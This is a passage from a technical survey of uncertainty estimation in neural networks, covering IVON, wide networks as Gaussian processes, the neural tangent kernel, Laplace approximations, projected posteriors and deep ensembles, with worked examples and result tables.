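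A single cause is therefore unlikely. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that a cold posterior can help only if the Bayesian posterior underfits the data. Augmentation, curation and a poor prior can all make it underfit. An improvement from cooling is then a sign that the prior or likelihood is wrong for the task, not that averaging over weights is a mistake.

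### IVON and recent results

Until recently, large networks were also hard to train with variational inference. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) introduced an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), which needs about as much compute as AdamW, a standard optimiser. IVON keeps the independent Gaussians but learns their widths from the curvature of the loss.

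At each step, IVON draws weights w from the current Gaussians and computes the gradient there. It then multiplies each weight's gradient by (w − m)/s². If the loss is a parabola, the gradient changes in proportion to w − m, so the average of this product is the curvature. IVON keeps a running average h of these estimates, divides its steps by it, and sets

s = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

where δ is the weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples. With a million examples and negligible weight decay, a weight with curvature 0.01 gets a standard deviation of 0.01, and one with curvature 0.0001 gets 0.1.

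On ImageNet, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.022, compared with 76.6% and 0.038 for SGD. It also trained a language model of 773 million weights to a slightly better fit than AdamW. On CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues compared several methods on the same small network:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
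| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON runs combined | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON had the best NLL of the methods that train a single network, but the ensemble did better. The IVON paper includes a one-dimensional example where IVON's uncertainty rises between clusters. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than the comparisons with exact references that revealed the problem.

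The width of IVON's posterior also depends on a setting, λ. Setting λ to the number of examples gives the standard Bayesian objective. Any other value widens or narrows the posterior for reasons unrelated to the amount of data, much as a temperature does. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) lowers λ to make a model's answers more varied during reinforcement learning.

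Researchers have trained language models from scratch with IVON only in experiments on small models. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) improved IVON's fit on a model of 125 million weights, but the correction needed more computation to reach similar results. For larger models, researchers usually apply Bayesian methods only to small added modules, which the section on language models covers.

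The main remaining drawback is the computation needed at prediction time, because averaging over 64 weight samples takes 64 passes through the network. Using fewer samples brings smaller gains. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), averaging eight samples reduced ECE from 18.6% to 15.6% on one group of questions and left accuracy at 67%, so the model was still badly overconfident.

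Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, replace the samples with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through every layer. If a weight has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and its input has mean 3 and variance 0.2, their product has mean 6 and variance

(0.1 + 2²) × 0.2 + 0.1 × 3² = 1.72

provided the two are independent. Since this is not quite true inside a network, the errors build up from layer to layer. The method corrects them with a few scaling factors, which it fits on held-out data. It takes two to three times as long as an ordinary prediction.

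They judged the result partly by coverage, the share of inputs a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, coverage at a 1% error rate was 52.8% with IVON's mean weights alone, 56.0% with four samples and 56.9% with the single-pass method. For a convolutional network on ImageNet, coverage barely changed, from 23.7% with the mean weights to 23.8% with the single-pass method. Temperature scaling of the mean network, which doesn't use the learned variances, also gave about the same ECE on ImageNet as the single-pass method, at 1.3% compared with 1.4%.

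## Wide and linearised networks as Gaussian processes

The methods of the previous section approximate the posterior over a network's weights because no formula for it exists. But a neural network becomes a Gaussian process when its layers are infinitely wide, or when it is replaced by a linear approximation around its trained weights. The formulas for the GP mean and variance then apply exactly.

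### Infinitely wide networks

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units and a single output:

f(x) = b + Σ vⱼ φ(hⱼ(x))

The sum runs over the units. For unit j, hⱼ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, vⱼ is the output weight, and φ is a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. We draw all the weights and biases at random from independent Gaussians with mean zero, with variance B for the output bias b and A/N for each vⱼ. At any input x, the N terms of the sum are then independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem the distribution of the sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The excess kurtosis of the output measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. With ReLU units and no biases, it is 15/N, which is 1.5 for ten units and 0.015 for a thousand.

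The theorem also has a multivariate version, which makes the outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly Gaussian. This property defines a Gaussian process. Radford Neal published the argument in the 1990s.

The kernel follows from multiplying f(x) by f(x′) and averaging. Products of two different output weights average to zero, which leaves

k(x, x′) = B + A E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))]

where the expectation is over the random weights of one hidden unit. Dividing the variance of the output weights by N, as in the previous section, keeps this kernel finite.

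Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by applying the same argument to one layer after another. If the values entering a layer's nonlinearity follow a GP with kernel kₗ₋₁, the values entering the next one follow a GP with kernel

kₗ(x, x′) = B + A E[φ(z) φ(z′)]

Here z and z′ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and kₗ₋₁ gives their variances and covariance. The recursion starts from k₀(x, x′) = B + A x·x′/d for inputs with d dimensions. Lee and colleagues let the layers become infinitely wide one at a time, while Matthews and colleagues, in concurrent work, let all the layers widen together.

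For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form:

E[φ(z) φ(z′)] = √(Var z · Var z′) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π

where cos θ is the correlation between z and z′. Suppose A is 2, B is 0, and the inputs are two points in the plane at distance 1 from the origin, with an angle of 60 degrees between them. The variance at each point is then 1 at every depth. The covariance between the points starts at 0.50 and rises to 0.61 after one hidden layer, 0.68 after two and 0.90 after ten. In a very deep ReLU network it approaches the variance, so the kernel hardly distinguishes one input from another. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy dropped towards random guessing when this difference became too small for the computer to represent.

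Given the kernel, Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network is ordinary GP regression and needs no sampling or gradient descent. Lee and colleagues compared this regression with finite-width networks, treating the class labels as numerical targets so that the exact formulas applied. The table gives test accuracy for the best ReLU models.

| Training data | Finite network | Infinitely wide network (GP) |
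|---|---|---|
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 92.5% | 92.8% |
| 50,000 handwritten digits | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| 45,000 CIFAR-10 images | 53.1% | 55.7% |

As the finite networks got wider, their accuracy approached the GP's. The GP also gave a variance for every prediction, and this variance was informative about the error. Groups of 100 test images with a higher predicted squared error had a higher actual error.

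These results are from 2017 and concern fully connected networks, which ignore how the pixels are arranged. The convolutional networks of the previous section classified around 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Part of that difference comes from convolution, which a kernel can also incorporate, so the comparison does not isolate the value of learned features. But the recursion fixes the kernel before any data arrive, so an infinitely wide network of this kind, like any fixed kernel, can't learn new features. Exact GP regression with this kernel also takes computing time proportional to n³.

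### The neural tangent kernel

The wide-network kernel describes random networks before training. A different kernel describes how gradient descent changes them. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to all the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, subtracts

η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(xᵢ)

from the weights, where the sum runs over the training examples. To first order, the output at another input x falls by

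η Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) g(x)·g(xᵢ)

An error at xᵢ therefore changes the prediction at x in proportion to the product of the two gradients. Jacot and colleagues named this product the neural tangent kernel in 2018:

Θ(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

The gradient of a straight line with respect to its intercept and slope is (1, x), so the tangent kernel is 1 + xx′. This is the straight-line kernel from the section on how a GP computes its variance.

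In a network of ordinary width, the gradients change as the weights move, and so does the tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random start. A network with constant gradients is a linear function of its weights, so the result of training has a formula. If f₀ is the random function before training, X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets, training to zero error gives

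f(x) = f₀(x) + cᵀ(y − f₀(X))

with c = Θ(X, X)⁻¹Θ(X, x). The network keeps its random starting function and adds a correction that makes it pass through the data.

### Why a wide ensemble is not a posterior sample

Suppose many infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and train on the same data. Their average prediction is cᵀy, which is the mean of a GP with kernel Θ and no noise. Their spread comes from f₀(x) − cᵀf₀(X), whose variance is

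k(x, x) − 2cᵀk(X, x) + cᵀk(X, X)c

This formula uses two kernels, whereas a GP posterior uses one. The random initial functions have covariance k, the wide-network kernel, but gradient descent corrects them with weights c that come from the tangent kernel Θ. The ensemble's variance is therefore not a GP posterior variance unless the two kernels are proportional, which they generally aren't when all layers are trained.

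The size of the difference is easy to calculate for the two inputs at 60 degrees and one hidden layer. The wide-network kernel is 1 at each input and 0.61 between them. The tangent kernel equals the wide-network kernel plus a contribution from the first-layer weights, which makes it 2 at each input and 0.94 between them. After one noise-free observation at the first input, the variances at the second are:

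| Model | Variance before the observation | Variance after it |
|---|---|---|
| GP with the wide-network kernel | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Ensemble trained by gradient descent | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GP with the tangent kernel | 2.00 | 1.56 |

Training only the last layer would make the ensemble match the first row exactly, because the last layer's contribution to the tangent kernel is the wide-network kernel. The earlier layers would stay random, so the network could not learn features at any width.

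He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train every layer and match the third row instead. An ordinary network's starting function lacks the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the earlier layers, so they add it by hand. For each network, they draw a second set of random weights, set the last layer of this set to zero, and call the result w′. They then add the function

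δ(x) = g₀(x)·w′

to the network's output, where g₀ is the gradient at the starting weights. This function stays fixed while the network trains. The total starting function now varies according to Θ, the kernel that also governs the correction, and each trained network is an exact sample from the posterior of the GP with kernel Θ. For noisy observations, the method also adds random noise to each network's targets and penalises large weight changes.

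The addition adds little overhead, because automatic differentiation can compute δ(x) without storing the full gradient. He and colleagues prove that in the infinite-width limit their ensemble makes more conservative predictions than an ordinary one. In their experiments with finite networks, the ensemble closely matched the exact posterior where they could compute it, and outperformed ordinary ensembles on some tests with unfamiliar inputs.

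The exact result requires squared error and infinite width. A practical network's tangent kernel changes during training, which is how the network learns features, so an ensemble of such networks need not match any GP posterior. Feature learning usually improves accuracy enough to justify losing the exact result. Ordinary ensembles may still estimate uncertainty well without the posterior interpretation, which the next section examines.

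### Linearising a trained network

A network of ordinary width can still become a GP after training. Let w\* be the trained weights, and let g(x) now be the gradient at w\*. For weights close to w\*,

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w\*) + g(x)ᵀ(w − w\*)

The right-hand side is linear in w but can be as complicated a function of x as the network itself. Suppose the weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean w\* and covariance matrix S. A linear function of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, w\*) and variance

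E[g(x)ᵀ(w − w\*)(w − w\*)ᵀg(x)] = g(x)ᵀ S g(x)

The covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is g(x)ᵀ S g(x′), by the same calculation. The outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, so the linearised network is a GP whose mean is the trained network's prediction. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) starts from a Gaussian approximation to the weight posterior and relates it to GP inference in this way.

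The kernel depends on the trained weights, so the data help determine which inputs count as similar. The architecture does too. In the earlier example of an image with a one-pixel line, a GP that compared pixels had a variance of 0.87 for the shifted line after observing the original. A convolutional network that averages its filters' responses over the whole image gives the same output for both images, whatever its weights, as long as the line isn't near the image's edges. The two images therefore have the same gradient, and observing one reduces the variance for both equally.

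For regression with noise variance σ² and an independent Gaussian prior of variance 1/α on each weight, the posterior covariance of the linearised model is

S = (αI + GᵀG/σ²)⁻¹

where each row of G is the gradient at one training input. For a straight line, whose gradient is (1, x), the formula g(x)ᵀ S g(x) gives the Bayesian variance from the section on point estimates. GP regression with kernel g(x)·g(x′)/α gives the same result. The computer can therefore invert either a matrix with one row per weight or one with a row per observation, whichever is smaller.

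### The Laplace approximation

For networks, the covariance S usually comes from MacKay's Laplace approximation. Let L(w) be minus the log of the likelihood times the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay finds a minimum w\* of this function, where its gradient is zero. Close to the minimum,

L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The posterior is proportional to e⁻ᴸ, so this approximation makes it a Gaussian with mean w\* and covariance H⁻¹. Weights that the data determine precisely have a high curvature and a small variance. *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) gives this derivation and a cheaper version that computes the curvature from a small batch of data.

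The approximation works on an already trained network without changing its weights. But it describes the posterior only near one solution, so it cannot represent other peaks that separate training runs might reach. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls it a pragmatic local estimate rather than a faithful description of all plausible weights.

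In a real network, H can have negative curvature in some directions, which would mean a negative variance. Most implementations therefore use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which drops the network's own second derivatives:

H ≈ αI + Σ cᵢ g(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ

The factor cᵢ is 1/σ² for regression and p(1 − p) for a two-class classifier with predicted probability p. For regression, the inverse of this matrix is the S of the linearised model.

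A full covariance matrix is too large for most networks. With a million weights it has 10¹² entries, as many as the kernel matrix for a million observations. Daxberger and colleagues brought the common reductions together in one framework in 2021:

- A diagonal approximation keeps one variance per weight and ignores all correlations.
- A Kronecker-factored approximation treats the layers as independent and describes each one by two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2 million entries instead of 10¹².
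- A low-rank approximation keeps only the directions in weight space with the highest curvature.
- A last-layer approximation treats all the earlier weights as known. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights, and its full covariance has about 26 million entries.

The last-layer form is a case of subnetwork approximation, which treats a chosen subset of the weights as uncertain. Researchers also apply the Laplace approximation to small modules added to language models, as a later section describes.

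Each reduction changes the predictive variance. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) warns that common simplifications give zero variance to the directions they discard, which makes the posterior overconfident. In the straight-line example, treating the intercept as known reduces the standard deviation at input 5 from 0.63 to 0.50.

Although a linearised network's kernel is learned, the overall size of its uncertainty also depends on the prior precision α, which the user has to choose or fit. In directions that the training data do not constrain, the weight variance is 1/α, so halving α doubles it. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) notes that α strongly affects the predictive variance but that there is no way to choose it in advance. Users usually fit it by maximising the marginal likelihood,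 as they do with the length scale of a GP.

### Why sampling without linearising underfits

Another way to use the Laplace approximation is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the original network with them. This often gives much worse predictions than a linear approximation, even though it seems more faithful.

A network with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = uvx, with a prior variance of 1 on each weight and one observation of 1 at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01. Training ends with u and v both close to 1. Raising u and lowering v by the same small amount hardly changes the product, so the Gauss–Newton matrix has no curvature from the data in this direction, and the Laplace approximation gives this direction the full prior variance of 1. A Gaussian sample can therefore move far enough to reach weights such as u = 2 and v = 0, where the output at x = 1 is 0 instead of the observed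 1.

| Prediction at x = 1, where the target is 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Original network with sampled weights | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The weights that fit the data lie on the curve uv = 1, but the Gaussian extends along a tangent to that curve. In the linearised network, every point on the tangent fits the data equally well. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the curvature of the linearised network's loss, so predictions from that network are consistent with the matrix.

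Large networks have many such directions. In 2024, Hrittik Roy, Marco Miani and colleagues compared both kinds of prediction with a third method. This method replaces the single Gaussian draw with many small random steps and recomputes the curvature after each one, so the samples can follow the curve. The last column of the table shows how well each method's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of house-number photos.

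| Method | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 and SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, original network | 14.6% | 9.8% | 71.7% | 0.60 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 92.6% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 0.85 |
| Small steps, original network | 98.7% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 0.86 |

All three datasets have ten classes, and sampling from the Gaussian reduced accuracy on the first two almost to the level of random guessing. Results from the small-step method show that the problem is the Gaussian's shape, which doesn't suit the original network, rather than the network itself.

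### Confidence far from the data

Gaussian uncertainty over the weights also limits how confident ReLU classifiers become on distant inputs. In the section on point estimates, a classifier with logit 2x had a confidence about 2 in a billion below 1 at x = 10. Suppose its weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2 and variance 1. The logit at x then has mean 2x and standard deviation x, so its uncertainty grows in proportion to its mean.

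A common approximation to the averaged probability divides the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before applying the logistic function. At x = 1 this gives 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the point estimate. As x grows, the approximation levels off at 0.96 and the exact average at 0.977. The latter is the probability that the weight is positive, because the weight's sign alone determines the class when x is large.

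Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that Gaussian distributions over the weights have this effect in ReLU networks generally. Hein and colleagues had shown that a ReLU network is eventually linear along any straight path away from the origin. Both the mean logit and its standard deviation therefore grow in proportion to distance, and their ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues also show that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough, so adding the correction to a trained network takes little computation.

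The guarantee only prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 as an input moves away from the data, so confidence can still be very high. If the weight variance in the example were 0.25 instead of 1, the exact limit would be 0.99997. A later section discusses whether a model's uncertainty should keep rising away from the data.

### Projected posteriors

Several recent methods use the structure of the linearised network to avoid crude approximations of the covariance matrix. When a network has more weights than training outputs, moving the weights in some directions leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged to first order. In 2024, Miani, Roy and Hauberg proposed a posterior that keeps the prior variance in these directions and has zero variance in all others. The linearised model's posterior approaches this one as the assumed noise goes to zero.

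Take the quadratic a + bx + cx², trained on the targets 0 and 1 at inputs 0 and 1, and suppose training ends with the line y = x. The only free direction raises c and lowers b by the same amount, which adds a multiple of x(x − 1) to the function. These are the same functions that fitted both points in the section on point estimates. With a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the predictive standard deviation is

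|x(x − 1)| / √2

It is zero at both training inputs, 0.18 at input 0.5 and 14 at input 5.

Finding the free directions is harder in a large network. For 50,000 images and ten classes, calculating them directly would require inverting a matrix with 500,000 rows and columns. Miani and colleagues process the data in batches instead. They start with a random vector of weight changes, remove the part that would alter the predictions on the first batch, then do the same for each remaining batch. Correcting for one batch can partly undo the correction for another, so they repeat the cycle until the vector barely alters the predictions on any batch. For a batch of 32 images, the matrix has only 320 rows and columns, and each cycle takes about as long as one pass of ordinary training.

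The projected posterior performed almost the same as the point estimate on familiar test images. On CIFAR-10, both had an accuracy of 89.4%, an average confidence of 95.2% and an NLL of 0.422, so the projected posterior avoided underfitting but did not correct the overconfidence. A less computationally demanding version for networks with many outputs, which preserves only the loss on each training example, reduced accuracy to 85.5% and raised the NLL to 2.64. In 2025, Fadel and colleagues used the same projection in a variational method that outperformed IVON with the same memory but was notably slower.

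### Compressing the curvature

Some applications need only the variance of a prediction, not samples of the weights. With a prior variance of 1 and a single output, the projected posterior's variance at x is

‖g(x)‖² − ‖Uᵀg(x)‖²

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span all the weight changes affecting the training predictions. The second term removes the part of the gradient that the training data have already determined.

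The Lanczos algorithm can find the most important of these directions. It repeatedly multiplies the curvature matrix by a vector, which software can do without building the matrix. But storing 100 directions for a network of 200 million weights takes 80 gigabytes of memory, because they contain 20 billion numbers at 4 bytes each.

Miani, Lorenzo Beretta and Hauberg reduced this in 2024 by compressing each direction as soon as the algorithm produces it. They multiply it by a random matrix that approximately preserves lengths and angles, and keep only the short result, called a sketch. The sketch length needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of weights. If each sketch had a million numbers, the 100 directions would take up 100 million numbers. The random matrix adds about one number per weight, bringing the total to about 1.2 gigabytes.

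They compared how well this method and others detect unfamiliar inputs, allowing each method to store three numbers per weight, or 2.4 gigabytes for the largest network. The table gives the AUROC for one test per network. The ImageNet figure is the average over eight classes that they left out of training.

| Network | Weights | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Sketched Lanczos | Low-rank linearised Laplace |
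|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 15,000 | Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| LeNet | 40,000 | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| ResNet | 200,000 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Visual attention network | 4 million | Faces | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Swin transformer | 200 million | ImageNet | Left-out classes | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Sketching usually did better than storing a few directions in full with the same memory, and it made the calculation possible for a network of 200 million weights. Its detection of unfamiliar inputs was uneven. On the smallest network it had an AUROC of 0.26, so the network was usually more uncertain about familiar digits than about clothing, while a diagonal Laplace approximation and an ensemble both reached 0.94. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, sketching did better than both the diagonal approximation, which scored 0.55, and the ensemble,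 which scored 0.46. The results for the largest network come from a single trained model and range from 0.83 for volcanoes to 0.37 for odometers.

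## Deep ensembles and disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained separately on the same data from its own random starting weights. Their predictions differ at inputs where the output depends on which solution training reached. Every function x + c x(x − 1) in the section on point estimates passed through both training points. If three training runs ended with c equal to −1, 0 and 1, their predictions at input 5 would be −15, 5 and 25, with a standard deviation of 16. The standard deviation would be 0.2 at input 0.5 and zero at the two training inputs.

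Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. It has three steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a predictive distribution, and a loss that is a proper scoring rule. For classification this is the usual cross-entropy. For regression the network outputs a mean and a variance, and the loss is the Gaussian NLL.
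2. Train M such networks on the full training set, each with new random weights and a new random order of the data.
3. Average the M predictive distributions with equal weights.

The recommended number of networks, M, is 5. Each network can also be trained on copies of the inputs altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on some datasets but made little difference to larger ensembles.

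Five networks need five times the computation of one network, in training and at every prediction, and five times the memory. They do not interact, so they can train at the same time on separate machines.

Each tree in an ensemble of decision trees is usually trained on a different random resample of the data. A resample of n examples drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles of neural networks worse. Random initial weights and random data order made the networks differ enough.

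### Combining the members

For classification, the ensemble's probability for each class is the average of the members' probabilities. For regression, if member m predicts mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the combined mean μ is the average of the μₘ, and the combined variance is

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The average of the members' variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The variance of their means measures their disagreement and estimates the epistemic uncertainty. If two networks predict 8 and 12, each with variance 1, the combined mean is 10 and the combined variance is 1 + 4 = 5. The exact average of the two predicted distributions is a mixture with two peaks. Replacing it with one Gaussian is convenient but puts the highest density at 10, where both networks assign low density.

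Five members give only a rough estimate of the disagreement. If their means were independent Gaussian draws, the estimated variance would have a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

On ImageNet, most of the benefit came from the first few networks:

| Networks | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

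Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The entropy of the predictions rose as they added networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Splitting the entropy

For classification, the split between aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement uses entropy instead of variance. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the disagreement is the total minus the aleatoric part. Entropy is in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and a prediction of 50% for each of two classes has an entropy of 1 bit.

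| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The top two rows correspond to the doctors in the first section, who either contradict each other or all find the case unclear. The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, so distinguishing the cases requires the members' separate predictions. The last row shows a limit of the method, which gives low estimates of both kinds of uncertainty if both networks make the same confident mistake on an unfamiliar input.

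The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the average number of bits someone would learn about the label from being told which member is right. It depends on both the distance between the predictions and how close they are to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a disagreement of 0.007 bits, whereas 0.99 and 0.89, which are just as far apart, give 0.037 bits. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain this for two classes by deriving an approximation that applies when the members' predictions are close together. The mutual information in bits is then approximately 0.72 times their variance divided by p(1 − p), where p is the true probability, so the same variance produces more disagreement when the outcome is nearly certain.

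### Why separate starts give different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks by their predictions, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from separate random starts, and also used several methods to draw networks from near a single solution. The table gives the average disagreement among five networks from each source on SVHN, a set of house-number photos that none of the networks saw in training.

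| Source of the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Independent Gaussians around one solution | 0.034 |

Networks sampled further from a solution disagreed more but were less accurate. Separately trained networks disagreed while each stayed accurate. This advantage grew on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

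The usual explanation for why networks disagree is that training from different initial weights leads to different low regions of the loss landscape, a surface whose height at each weight setting is the training loss. Networks within one region make similar predictions. Curved paths of low loss connect the regions, but Fort and colleagues found that predictions changed along such a path while accuracy stayed nearly constant.

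These results help explain the weakness of methods that describe only one solution, such as Monte Carlo dropout and most variational inference. They also suggest combining such methods with ensembles, and averaging over each solution's neighbourhood as well as over separately initialised networks improved results further. But the results do not establish that the spread of an ensemble's predictions is the right size.

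### Whether an ensemble approximates the posterior

If ensemble members were samples from the Bayesian posterior, their spread would be clearly justified as a measure of uncertainty, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They reasoned that Bayesian averaging assumes one weight setting is right and narrows down which one as data accumulate, whereas an ensemble combines several models into a more powerful one.

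*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging. The members share an architecture and a dataset, so with enough data they should settle on the same explanation, as a posterior does. Bayesian averaging also aims to compute the average prediction, which does not require faithful samples from the posterior. A second weight setting adds little to that average if it gives nearly the same function as the first, but adds a lot if it comes from a different region of weight space.

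They tested this on a one-dimensional regression problem, using 200 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chains as a reference. Between clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks had similar uncertainty to the reference, while variational inference was far too confident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer to the reference, but drawing more variational samples hardly helped. In the larger comparison in the section on Bayesian neural networks, an ensemble's predictions were also closer to HMC's than mean-field variational inference's were.

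*A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) describes deep ensembles and variational inference as optimising a probability distribution over weights. Of the two, only variational inference penalises distributions that depart from the prior. If 70% of random starts lead to one solution and 30% to another, a large ensemble weights them 0.7 and 0.3, whatever their posterior probabilities are.

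*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble is an exact Bayesian average under a prior learned from the data. The marginal likelihood is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the best-fitting weights, and the posterior is then identical to the prior. But a prior concentrated on a single best-fitting network gives an equally high marginal likelihood, so the argument does not explain why the spread among several networks should be the right size.

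Fitting a straight line is a counterexample to the Bayesian reading of ensemble disagreement. Least squares on the two training points has only one solution, so every member of an ensemble of lines would end at y = x and the disagreement would be zero everywhere, whereas the Bayesian standard deviation at input 5 was 0.63. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg include in their survey, address this by pulling each network towards its own random draw from the prior. Ordinary ensembles of infinitely wide networks do not generally match a GP posterior either, as the previous section showed.

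Jain and Bates measured how much uncertainty an ensemble misses. They gave the training examples random weights, trained an ensemble on the reweighted data, and repeated this many times. The total disagreement then has two parts, one from changing the data and one from the randomness of training. On two datasets of everyday photographs, one of skin images and one of news articles, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the training part. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement was 0.83 to 0.94 times the training part. By these ratios, an ordinary ensemble captured between about 54% and 78% of the total.

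Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger part of a theoretically justified estimate. They prove that the total estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as data accumulate, but the proof assumes that training finds a single best weight setting. Under that assumption, training would add no randomness, as with the straight line. The theorem therefore does not justify the part of the estimate that comes from training randomness, which was the larger part in the experiments. The results are better evidence of what makes up an ensemble's disagreement than of how well the ensemble matches a posterior.

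### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one, so a fair comparison is with a larger single network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the standard test images and 0.210 on a newer, harder test set. The ensemble and the wider network also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains on each image over one small network had a correlation of 0.81 on the standard set and 0.76 on the harder one.

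When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its Brier score is lower than their average score by exactly the variance of those predictions, summed over the classes, so averaging helps more when the members disagree more. For example, if two members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, their average Brier score is 0.905 and the ensemble's is 0.500. The difference of 0.405 is the summed variance, whichever class is correct. Disagreement also correlates with the wider network's gains, which suggests that it largely indicates where a more capable model would do better.

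Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles on unfamiliar data. Ensembles disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but each member is also less certain on the shifted images. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the disagreement was almost equal. Samples from an exact Bayesian posterior should still disagree more on the shifted images, so Abe and colleagues advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

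A comparison of ensembles with more than 200 single models found that a single model's accuracy on shifted data was largely predictable from its accuracy on familiar data, and that ensembles followed the same trend. A later study, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), found that training large networks to disagree more with each other often made their ensemble worse.

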